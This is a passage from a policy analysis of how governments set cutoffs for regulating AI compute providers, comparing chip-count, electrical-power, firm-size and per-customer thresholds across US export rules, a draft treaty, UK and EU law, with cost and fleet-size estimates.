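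The treaty would, however, reduce the number of places that need inspecting. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Thousands of owners could then keep their chips in a few hundred declared facilities, and the regulator would deal mainly with the firms that run them.

A fixed cutoff has a different problem here. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three every year. On that trend, 16 H100s could do in 2027 what took 144 in 2025. This is one reason they would also ban much research on training methods, which is a very severe restriction to impose for the sake of a stable cutoff.

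The same arithmetic applies to the American test. After three years of threefold annual improvement, a cluster of about 3,700 H100s can train what took 101,100 in 2023. A regulator that raises the cutoff to keep its list of firms short lets increasingly capable clusters go unreported. If it instead lowers the cutoff to keep track of the same capabilities, it would soon have to bind hundreds of firms. Leaving the cutoff at 10<sup>20</sup> is a compromise between the two, though probably not a deliberate one.

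A cutoff of 16 chips is far too low for customer identification. The 2026 rule, which is already strict about foreign customers, has a limit 47 times higher. The treaty's cutoff makes sense only if a government wants to prevent nearly all unsupervised training, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for that doesn't exist yet.

### Cutoffs on electrical power

A government can also measure a data centre by its electricity supply, as several already do for reasons that have little to do with AI. The UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, sets the cutoff at a "rated IT load" of 1 megawatt. This is the power supply to the installed computing equipment in normal operation, excluding cooling. The cutoff is 10 megawatts for an enterprise data centre, which serves only its owner's IT needs.

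These figures come from the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which would regulate data centres as essential services. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* places it at the Report Stage in the House of Lords, near the end of its passage. It was not yet law on 19 October 2026, when the government tabled an amendment on AI-related incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The data-centre duties would also require secondary legislation to take effect.

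The EU has a lower cutoff in its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centre owners and operators to publish energy data every year if the power demand of their installed IT equipment is at least 500 kilowatts. Singapore's parliament passed a licensing law on 7 October 2026 for data centres that need at least 10 megawatts or earn enough from local users. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres qualify. In the United States, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* uses a cutoff of 100 megawatts of new load for AI, but only to decide which projects can get faster permits.

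The table converts these cutoffs into numbers of chips, assuming that AI chips use all the power. The third column uses CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per H100, and the last uses the Abilene ratio of 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

| Cutoff | Megawatts | H100s | H100-equivalents with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting duty | 0.5 | 340 | 430 |
| UK, most data centres | 1 | 680 | 860 |
| UK enterprise sites; Singapore | 10 | 6,800 | 8,600 |
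| US faster permits | 100 | 68,000 | 86,000 |

By coincidence, 1 megawatt of AI chips is close to the 758 H100s in the 2026 rule, and 10 megawatts is close to the 8,000 H100-equivalents that a slow 8-bit training run would need. A British register would therefore include almost every commercial site that could host a customer of the size BIS worries about. It would also include many sites full of ordinary servers, such as those holding a bank's records, because a power cutoff applies whatever the servers are used for.

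Power cutoffs also change in effect as chips become more efficient, though this is less visible. Replacing the chips at a 1-megawatt site doesn't change its power capacity, so it doesn't add firms to the regulated list. But the largest site below the cutoff can now hold about 860 H100-equivalents instead of 680. The UK plans to adjust its scope over time, which would let it lower the cutoff as efficiency improves.

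Ten operators earn 80% of the revenue in the British data centre market and control two-thirds of live capacity, according to the UK government. A cutoff of 1 megawatt adds firms from the remaining third to the list. Some of those firms will be landlords, because the duty applies to the physical structure and its power, cooling and security. A cloud company with its own buildings may face two sets of duties, one for the cloud service and one for the data centre. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that Microsoft wants an exclusion for such cases.

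### Reporting, inspection and separate sites

An operator can check all of these cutoffs by multiplying the number of chips it bought by the speed on the data sheet. BIS estimated that its proposal would take 5,000 hours of paperwork a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time, including the questions about models. This is trivial for Microsoft or Google, but a small company with one server would find even a fraction of it annoying.

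| Cutoff | Cheap to report | What an inspector could check | Separate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Location, number and type of chips | Chips and network equipment | Each data centre counts alone |
| Commerce proposal and SB 1047 | The same | The same, plus links between sites | Count together if "data center networking" of the required speed joins them |
| Draft treaty | The same, plus serial numbers and connections | Each chip against the register | Count together above 25 Gbit/s, or if they share work |
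| UK bill and EU duty | Electrical load of the IT equipment | Electrical equipment and power bills | Each data centre appears to count alone |

Peak speed is much easier to verify than a customer's total operations, because an inspector can count chips without seeing what anyone runs on them. The draft treaty goes furthest, requiring governments to submit a register of clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Power is even easier for an outsider to check, because the electricity company has its own records. The British regulator, Ofcom, could also enter the premises and interview staff. But operators would routinely give it only names, addresses and contacts, unless the government later added information about chips or customers to the requirements.

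Network conditions are harder to apply. The American texts don't specify whether 100 or 300 gigabits per second refers to one cable or to all the connections between two machines. It is also unclear whether "data center networking" includes a cable between two towns. The draft treaty is clearer, since it adds up the bandwidth between separate machines and also covers any chips "networked to perform workloads together". The November 2026 rule also counts linked data centres together.

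CoreWeave shows how much the definition of a site can matter. Its working fleet at the end of 2025 was nearly eight times the 16-bit cutoff, but its 43 data centres averaged about 18,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the cutoff. If its sites were of similar size, Order 14110 would have missed the sixth-largest owner of AI compute in the world. That may be acceptable for tracking a single training run, because the chips in a run usually sit close together, but it isn't for identifying customers, because a customer can rent from several sites under one contract and the operator bills all of it together.

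## Cutoffs on the size of the firm, and rules with no cutoff

A regulator can also set its cutoff by the size of the whole firm, so that a company like CoreWeave isn't exempt just because its chips are spread over 43 sites. Or it can drop the cutoff and bind every firm in the business, as the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 with a rule requiring all American cloud infrastructure providers to identify their foreign customers.

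### A rule for every cloud provider

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is based on two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 to address foreign hackers who rent American servers and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added foreign customers who train large AI models.

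The proposal applied to any US person offering "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software they choose. It covered free trials and rentals of part of a single machine. Commerce also counted content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and the services that translate web addresses into numbers. Providers did not need AI chips to be covered, so a firm renting out cheap virtual servers for personal websites would have had the same basic duties as Microsoft, although each could design procedures to suit its size and risks.

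Providers would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and verify who the customer was. They would have had to do the same for anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify to Commerce every year that their procedures were up to date.

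American resellers would have had the same duties but could have adopted their supplier's procedures. Commerce planned to reach foreign resellers through their American suppliers. A supplier would have had to make sure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, and give Commerce a copy of the programme within ten days of a request. If the supplier knew a reseller hadn't fixed a problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

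Providers also had to report, within 15 days, foreign customers who were training, or could train, a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model for later but suggested it might include the amount of training compute. A provider couldn't avoid the duty by failing to ask, because "knowledge" included deliberately ignoring the facts. An investment in a foreign company could also require a report if part of it took the form of cloud credits that the investor expected the company to use for training.

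A rule with no cutoff can still miss a lot of compute. Meta had no cloud business, so the proposal wouldn't have applied to its chips, which made up 11–12% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's training on Microsoft's chips wouldn't have triggered a report either, because OpenAI is American. A foreign neocloud with its own chips abroad would have had no duties.

Providers could apply for an exemption from customer identification if they had a programme for preventing abuse. The board or a designated senior manager had to approve the programme, which needed trained staff and a way to detect and respond to warning signs. Commerce would have consulted the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before granting an exemption, and could have revoked it at any time. The exemption didn't cover the reports on AI training. It would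 probably have suited the largest providers best, since they already have abuse teams, although Commerce hoped that an industry consortium would share tools with smaller firms.

### How many firms, and at what cost

Commerce's proposal was the widest customer identification rule proposed for the cloud, and the department estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, a range whose top is more than 70 times its bottom. The low figure counted a core group of American providers, and the high figure added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020. Commerce thought that most of these resellers didn't resell cloud services, but it had no figures on how many did.

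The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated the cost for each firm by multiplying hours of work by hourly rates of $118 for a manager and $157 for a lawyer, which include overheads.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Once** | | |
| Learning about the rule | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Designing an identification programme | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Teaching foreign resellers, if the firm has any | $15,730 | $15,730 |
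| **Every year** | | |
| Checking new accounts | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the programme | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying it to Commerce | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Handling reports on foreign resellers and AI training | $4,084 | $11,000 |

In the low case, a firm with no foreign resellers and nothing to report would pay about $10,500 a year. In the high case, a firm with foreign resellers and something to report would pay about $93,200. Only the cost of checking accounts depends directly on the number of new customers. Commerce assumed 100 new accounts a year in the low case and 1,000 in the high case, with each check taking 20 minutes and costing $39. The other tasks make up around 60% of the yearly cost in both cases, and a firm has to do most of them however few customers it has.

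The estimate for the whole industry ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. Commerce also put the government's own cost at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, each reviewed by two officials for ten hours at $102.30 an hour. Those inputs give $1,023,000, and the published total would be right for 200 notifications. SemiAnalysis tracked 209 providers in November 2025. At about $2,000 for each firm, reading the paperwork of every known neocloud would cost a regulator less than half a million dollars a year. Inspections and court cases would cost much more.

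Commerce considered excluding small firms but decided against it, because even a small provider could give an attacker a way to harm the wider network. This argument is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker may need only one cheap server. It is much weaker for AI training, because no customer could train a large model on a web host without AI chips.

### Objections from small and large providers

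The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the definition of infrastructure was vague enough to cover blogging platforms and online storage. BIS had claimed that the text matched the industry's understanding of these services.

The Coalition also argued that providers would have to identify everyone, because they can't tell who is foreign without checking. The text partly supports this. It exempted accounts that belonged only to Americans, but required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American. Large providers could respond by checking too much, while small ones without lawyers would be left unsure what the law required. For AI training, the Coalition wanted to let providers rely on a customer's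 own statement about its model. That would make reporting easier but wouldn't catch a customer who lied.

Its main objection on cost was that banks spend $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. The dollar amounts are 13 to 115 times Commerce's $39. The figures come from a survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in showing that manual reviews are expensive. A bank's review is also probably much more thorough than a check on someone renting a small server. Still, 20 minutes seems too short to trace the owners of a foreign company that uses several holding companies.

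A customer with 758 H100s pays about $13 million a year, so even at the bank's price of $4,500, a review would cost only 0.03% of one year's revenue from that customer. For a customer paying $10 a month, the same review would cost more than 37 years' revenue. The Coalition's objection is therefore much stronger against checking every account than against checking only large AI customers.

The Coalition also cited a presidential advisory committee, which concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. Criminals can use stolen identities to pass them. The finding may not apply to AI training, because a stolen identity is harder to hide behind when renting thousands of chips for months.

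Large providers also objected. Amazon Web Services argued that the rule could drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft and Google had earlier argued that their existing controls against abuse were enough, in comments that probably date from Commerce's first consultation in 2021 (Inside Cybersecurity, *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*).

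Both companies would have had to pay for the checks, so they weren't neutral. Amazon's argument is plausible for ordinary servers, because European hosts such as OVHcloud and Hetzner offer close substitutes. It is less convincing for very large AI customers, because American companies own most of the compute those customers could move to.

The proposal apparently never became a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Order 14110, which called for the reseller duties and the reports on AI training.

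The November 2026 rule on remote access has some of the same aims, but it works through chip licences and doesn't appear to create a general duty for American clouds to identify foreign customers. It has no test of firm size either, so a data centre with ten employees faces the same limit of 12 million TPP as a hyperscaler, and BIS can demand a licence for particular shipments by notifying the company, according to National Law Review. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS described the rule as written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests disagreement inside the government about issuing it. A return to the much broader 2024 proposal therefore looks unlikely for now.

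### Staff and turnover tests in Europe

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 uses firm size to determine which companies must meet its cybersecurity rules. It requires many kinds of business, including cloud and data-centre providers, to manage security risks and report serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. They don't have to identify their customers to the government, so NIS2 is useful here mainly as an example of a size cutoff.

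The directive generally applies to companies that are at least medium-sized under an EU definition from 2003, meaning they have at least 50 staff, or both turnover and a balance-sheet total above €10 million. Large companies in the most critical sectors, including cloud computing, face closer supervision. A company is large if it has at least 250 staff, or both turnover above €50 million and a balance-sheet total above €43 million.

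Some types of business are bound at any size, including public telecoms networks, providers of digital signatures, and the companies that run the internet's address system. A firm of any size is also bound if it is a country's only provider of an essential service, or if its failure could seriously affect public safety or cause wider disruption. Cloud providers aren't among the types bound at any size, so a small one is bound only if it meets one of these other conditions.

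Under the EU definition, companies in the same group generally count together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a business into subsidiaries. A new company has to estimate its figures for the current year, but an established one usually changes category only after it has been over the limits for two years in a row. CoreWeave's fleet grew almost fivefold in 2024 alone, so a small neocloud could become an important operator before its legal status changed.

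Britain's existing rules for cloud providers exempt small firms by broadly the same test. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill keeps that approach and extends it to companies that manage other firms' computer systems, while data centres get the separate cutoffs on electrical power. The bill would also let regulators designate suppliers as critical, including small ones, if their failure would disrupt essential or digital services in the UK. A neocloud whose only large customer was a foreign AI developer might not qualify, but a rule on compute could include a similar power with a different test.

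The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act is less relevant. When the European Commission announced it in April 2025, the aim was to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, not to have providers identify their customers.

### Few staff, many chips

CoreWeave's accounts show that headcount is a poor measure of an AI cloud's size. Its share prospectus gives 881 employees at the end of 2024, when it had 250,000 GPUs, or 284 per employee. Revenue for the year was $1.9 billion, or about $2.2 million per employee, and total assets were $17.8 billion, or about $20 million per employee.

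A smaller neocloud with 49 employees and CoreWeave's ratios would run about 13,900 GPUs. If they were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 105 days, at 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. A cutoff of 50 employees would exempt this company, but NIS2 would bind it because its revenue would be about $107 million and its assets almost $1 billion. At the same ratios, a firm with only six employees would exceed both of NIS2's financial thresholds.

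The table shows the largest fleet that each test could exempt. The estimates for the staff tests use CoreWeave's ratio of fleet size to staff. The estimate for the turnover test assumes that the firm rents out H100s at $2 an hour for 80–100% of the year, and that a euro is worth $1.15.

| A firm is exempt if it has | Largest exempt fleet |
|---|---|
| Turnover of €10 million or less | About 660–820 H100s |
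| Fewer than 50 staff | 13,900 GPUs |
| Fewer than 250 staff | 70,700 GPUs |
| 500 staff or fewer | 142,000 GPUs |

Commerce used 500 employees to describe small businesses in its cost estimates. Excluding firms of that size could have exempted an operator with 142,000 H100s, well above the 101,100 needed to meet the American cluster test at 16-bit speed. The turnover test is far better, and its cutoff happens to be close to the 758 H100s in the November 2026 rule.

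A real company with 49 staff might not match CoreWeave's ratio of chips to staff. Small firms often need more people per chip, because someone still has to handle sales, security and accounts. But they can need fewer if they outsource running the data centre or rent all their chips to one customer. A firm can also double its fleet without doubling its staff.

The financial tests also have a weakness, because NIS2 covers a firm with fewer than 50 staff only if it exceeds the limits on both turnover and assets. A reseller that owns no chips could have turnover of €100 million and assets below €10 million. Long leases usually appear on the balance sheet, but rentals of a year or less don't have to. Such a reseller could sell a lot of compute and still be exempt, even though it may be the only firm that knows the final customer's name. A rule on compute should bind a firm that exceeds either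 limit.

Revenue doesn't show what a firm sells. A revenue cutoff would bind a web host with €12 million in revenue and no AI chips, but it could miss a company with no revenue that uses 5,000 chips for its own research. Counting only revenue from AI compute would exclude the web host, but covering the research company would require counting chips.

### What an exemption is worth

The table compares Commerce's figures, excluding the one-off costs, with the revenue of firms of different sizes. Revenue for the neoclouds is estimated on the assumption that they rent out H100s at $2 an hour for 80% of the year.

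| Firm | Yearly revenue | Cost at $10,500 a year | Cost at $93,200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web host without AI chips | $0.5 million | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| Neocloud with 100 H100s | $1.4 million | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Neocloud with 758 H100s | $10.6 million | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Neocloud with 8,000 H100s | $112 million | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| CoreWeave in 2025 | $5.1 billion | 0.0002% | 0.002% |

The cost is serious for the smallest firms but hardly noticeable for those with thousands of chips. A very small host probably wouldn't reach the high estimate, which assumes 1,000 new accounts and three updates to its procedures a year. But even the low estimate could take a good part of its profit, with close to zero benefit for AI regulation.

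For a neocloud with 758 H100s, an exemption is worth at most about 0.9% of revenue, or less than two cents on a price of $2 an hour. Few customers would switch providers to save that much, and rental prices rose by far more, 30%, during early 2026. Commerce may have underestimated the costs. If each review cost $4,500 and the firm took on 20 new customers a year, the reviews would cost $90,000, still under 1% of revenue. With 1,000 new customers, they would cost $4.5 million, or 42% of revenue. Having many small customers makes the rule expensive more than being a small firm does.

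So an exemption wouldn't give small neoclouds much of a price advantage. It could still attract customers who want to avoid being identified, and they might pay well above the market price. A 10% premium on 758 H100s would bring in about $1.3 million a year, roughly 14 times the high estimate of the yearly compliance cost. If the regulated firms took even a month to check a new customer, an exempt firm that opened accounts the same day could appeal to honest customers too.

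These numbers support binding even quite small firms that have AI chips or resell access to them, and exempting firms that do neither. A cutoff at about €10 million of revenue from AI compute would exempt the firms for which compliance is most expensive, but a customer could still split an order among several exempt firms.

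## Cutoffs on what a customer rents or a buyer imports

A customer can split an order among exempt firms only if those firms have no duty to check who is renting. A rule can bind an operator of any size once one customer rents enough compute, or once one buyer imports enough chips. Under such a rule, a neocloud with 40 staff and one very large customer has the same duties as Microsoft, while a much bigger cloud that rents single servers to thousands of startups may have none.

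### Checks on frontier-scale customers

Egan and Heim (2023) made an early proposal of this kind in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US government would require operators to identify any customer renting enough compute to develop a frontier model, keep records on those customers and report high-risk ones. Smaller customers would rent as before. The government would set the threshold with the industry's help and keep revising it.

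They also saw the scheme as a way to close a gap in export controls, which covered the sale of chips but not their rental. Renting gives a government finer control than a sale does, because an operator can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time.

A customer needs 29,200 H100s to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a 100-day run. At $2 an hour for each chip, that customer pays about $512 million a year, so the cost of checks hardly matters. The right threshold is harder to set, because operators know more than officials about how customers use the chips but also have an interest in setting it high.

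### The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

The US government first tried a cutoff on imports. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with an exception for 18 close allies. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Buyers in the rest of the world had several ways to get chips:

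- **Small orders.** Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, according to Mondaq. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is 1,699 H100s.
- **Country caps.** BIS would normally approve larger orders until the country reached a cap. The White House put the cap at about 50,000 advanced chips per country.
- **Approved operators.** A company from the US or certain allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which let it build data centres almost anywhere with one authorisation. Companies from most other countries could apply for "national" status, which covered named locations up to a set size.

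Universal status suited hyperscalers best because its limits were percentages of a company's own fleet. BIS allowed an approved operator from an allied country to install up to 25% of its computing power outside the US and the allies, with no more than 7% in any one of those outside countries. It also wanted 60 days' notice before the operator moved chips between countries. The table applies the 25% and 7% limits to fleets at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

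| Operator | Fleet | Limit in one country (7%) | Limit outside the US and allies (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 350,000 | 1.25 million |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 60,000 | 213,000 |
| A neocloud with 57,000 | 57,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| A neocloud with 10,000 | 10,000 | 700 | 2,500 |

Google could therefore have put seven times as many chips in one country as all the unapproved buyers there could import under the cap. A neocloud with fewer than about 24,000 H100-equivalents would have gained less from the 7% allowance than from one year of small orders. Approval would also have required it to meet security requirements and report to BIS.

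The caps were also low for a country that wanted a large AI industry. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per H100, 50,000 chips need about 74 megawatts. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a panel discussion of the rule, that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. Not all of that capacity was for AI, but the chips allowed under the cap would have used only about a fortieth of it.

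Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after the industry and US allies protested, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed the small-order exception, the country caps and the approved status for data centres. Nobody therefore knows how well the caps would have worked or how many neoclouds would have won approval.

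### The limit of 12 million TPP

For the next 18 months, American policy dealt mainly with purchases. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign branches also need a licence to buy advanced chips, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. Renting the same chips in someone else's data centre still appeared legal, and Chinese companies reportedly did so on a large scale.

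BIS's rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted customers access to more than 12 million TPP. Restricted customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore a restricted customer.

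The limit falls between 757 H100s (11,984,824 TPP) and 758 (12,000,656 TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758, or 95 servers of eight |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
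| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The B300's figure reflects its speed at 4 bits, so a customer that trains at 8 bits reaches the limit with 223 B300s, even though those chips do only as much work as about 507 H100s.

The new limit of 12 million TPP is less than half of the old small-order exception, and it doesn't renew each year. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer who used the full exception each year could have imported nearly 5,100 H100s in three calendar years. A data centre now has to stay under the limit for as long as it serves restricted customers, or get a licence.

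The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, according to National Law Review, because chips installed there have never been exported. This is a large gap for a rule about remote access, since a Chinese company can connect to a machine in Virginia as easily as to one in Malaysia, and about 75% of the computing performance in one database of large AI clusters was in the United States. Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal on customer identification would have covered American sites.

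### Whose rentals count

The rule leaves open whether an operator has to add its restricted customers together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The table shows how much the answer matters.

| Arrangement | If customers count separately | If customers count together |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company rents 800 H100s at one site | Licence | Licence |
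| Four Chinese companies rent 200 each at one site | No licence | Licence |
| One Chinese company rents 400 at each of two linked sites | Licence | Licence |
| One Chinese company rents 400 from each of two unconnected operators | No licence | No licence |

If customers count separately, a data centre could rent 757 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, a total of 7,570, without a licence. Counting them together seems closer to the wording, which refers to access "to or for" companies, in the plural. It is also safer for an operator, which could lose future supplies of chips if it makes a mistake.

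Neither reading covers a customer who splits an order among independent operators, but each operator's share has to be small. A customer who wanted 29,200 H100s would need at least 39 operators.

An operator can't do the same by spreading a customer's chips over its own sites if those sites form "linked data centers". The rule defines these as facilities with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. A digital link is enough, so a hyperscaler may have to count its whole foreign cloud as one data centre.

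If the limit also applies to restricted customers' combined rentals, 758 Chinese startups renting one H100 each could push a hyperscaler over it, although those chips would be 0.015% of Google's fleet. A small neocloud with one site could rent out 757 H100s, perhaps most of what it owns, without a licence. The Diffusion Rule gave large operators larger allowances, but the new limit is the same for everyone and binds large linked networks first.

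Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping restricted customers' compute separate from everyone else's. Separate clusters would make the count easier and might help an operator argue that its sites aren't linked. But the operator would lose some of the efficiency of a shared pool, where one customer can use capacity another leaves idle.

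The rule also covers some customers from unrestricted countries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, its preamble includes any that train AI models ("Super Intelligence" in the rule) for a restricted company, help to train them, or provide models to one. Suppose a startup in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s, trains a model and licenses it to a Chinese retailer. The data centre may then need a licence, even though the startup has no Chinese owner and the retailer has never used the data centre's chips.

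This requires much more than identifying who pays the bill. An operator may have to change its contracts so that customers tell it whom they serve, and those customers may have to ask the same of their own. The word "providing" could be broad enough to include selling access to models over the internet, as many AI developers do, and a small operator has no practical way to check whether a restricted company is among the buyers.

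### The exemption for recommendation systems

Operators don't need a licence for compute that restricted customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. Online shops and social media companies depend on these systems. The exemption doesn't cover any system that generates new text, images, video or software, or that contains a model designed to do so.

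Anyone who relies on the exemption has to send BIS a report with the restricted company's name, the TPP it can use and the checks on it, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These reports could be valuable because they give BIS a list of some of the largest Chinese customers abroad. They are also one of the few ways the government routinely receives customer information under the rule.

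The exemption depends on what the customer's code does, which an operator normally can't inspect. A customer could run recommendations for six months and then use the same chips to train a language model. The usage pattern might not reveal the switch, because training a large recommendation model can look similar. The exemption doesn't appear to have a size limit, so a false statement could exempt far more than 758 H100s.

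Honest customers may have trouble too, because some recommendation systems now use language models to interpret what people read or buy. A system that contains a model designed to generate text falls outside the exemption, even if the customer never uses the model to write anything.

### From the chip seller to the customer

The rule reaches small operators mainly through the companies that sell them chips. Suppose a neocloud in Spain has 2,000 H100s and wants to buy 1,000 more from a server maker:

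1. The server maker asks the neocloud for the results of its customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.
2. If the neocloud shows that its restricted customers are below the limit, and nothing suggests otherwise, the sale can go ahead without a licence.
3. If they are above the limit, the server maker has to apply for a licence. BIS decides case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.
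4. If the neocloud refuses to answer, or can't, the law presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. It has to resolve the doubt, get a licence or cancel the sale.
5. When it sells without a licence, the server maker has to tell the neocloud about the 12-million limit and the need to check customers, and keep a record of that notice.
6. If the neocloud later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs authorisation itself. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, though they stay in the same rack.

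Existing customers also affect new purchases, because the limit applies to a data centre that "is providing or will provide" the access. A neocloud that already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company therefore can't buy another server for the same site without a licence, whoever the new server is for.

A regulator that binds operators directly has to find perhaps several hundred firms at a cutoff of this size. Under this rule, the sellers find them, because every neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips has to deal with Nvidia or with a company that builds servers around them. A server maker outside the US can't avoid the duty by arguing that American parts make up only a small share of its product, because the rule removes that defence for these chips.

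The rule also has an implicit size cutoff, since an operator with fewer than 758 H100s across its linked sites can't exceed the new limit. BIS guidance from May 2025 had focused sellers' attention on data centres above 10 megawatts, a size that could hold about 6,800 H100s. The new limit gives sellers a reason to question operators about a ninth of that size.

Chip sellers already had some influence over whom operators serve. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under that condition, a site with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new rule's limit.

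This method works best on operators that are growing. When a neocloud has all the chips it wants, no seller is asking about its customers, so BIS would need another way to learn whether it had signed a Chinese customer. This probably affects few firms for now, because almost every operator is buying, but it would matter more in a slump. Buyers of smuggled chips presumably don't answer questions about their customers.

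Resellers that own no chips are also harder to regulate. They buy no hardware, so the data centre operator, rather than a chip seller, has to question them. A reseller could avoid the licence requirement by lying about its customers, because the requirement depends on what the seller or operator knows. But "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so neither the seller nor the operator can safely ignore an obvious front company.

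Sellers also have a reason to be lenient, because they want the sale and the rule leaves them to judge what counts as "sufficient information". An operator might not want to show its customer list to Nvidia, which invests in some of its competitors. Independent auditors could confirm the checks without revealing every customer's name, if BIS were willing to accept their findings.

The rule therefore covers many operators but few customers. It can apply to a neocloud that no official has heard of, but an American or European company could rent 100,000 H100s there without appearing in any report, as long as it doesn't work for a restricted company. To serve Egan and Heim's purpose of monitoring frontier development no matter who does it, the rule would need a second cutoff that applied to everyone.

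### A 50% test for small data centres

An older rule may cover operators below the new limit. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another restricted country. BIS now says the rule covers chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to deliveries to those companies.

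The table applies both tests to data centres that rent to one Chinese company.

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP? | More than 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

The 50% test has no minimum size, so it could apply to a data centre with 16 chips if one Chinese company used nine of them. For small operators with one main customer, it is therefore stricter than the new limit. It is far more lenient for large operators, since Google could rent millions of chips to one company before that company used half of Google's fleet. Together, the two tests make it hard for a neocloud of any size to do most of its business with Chinese customers.

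### Licences for five countries

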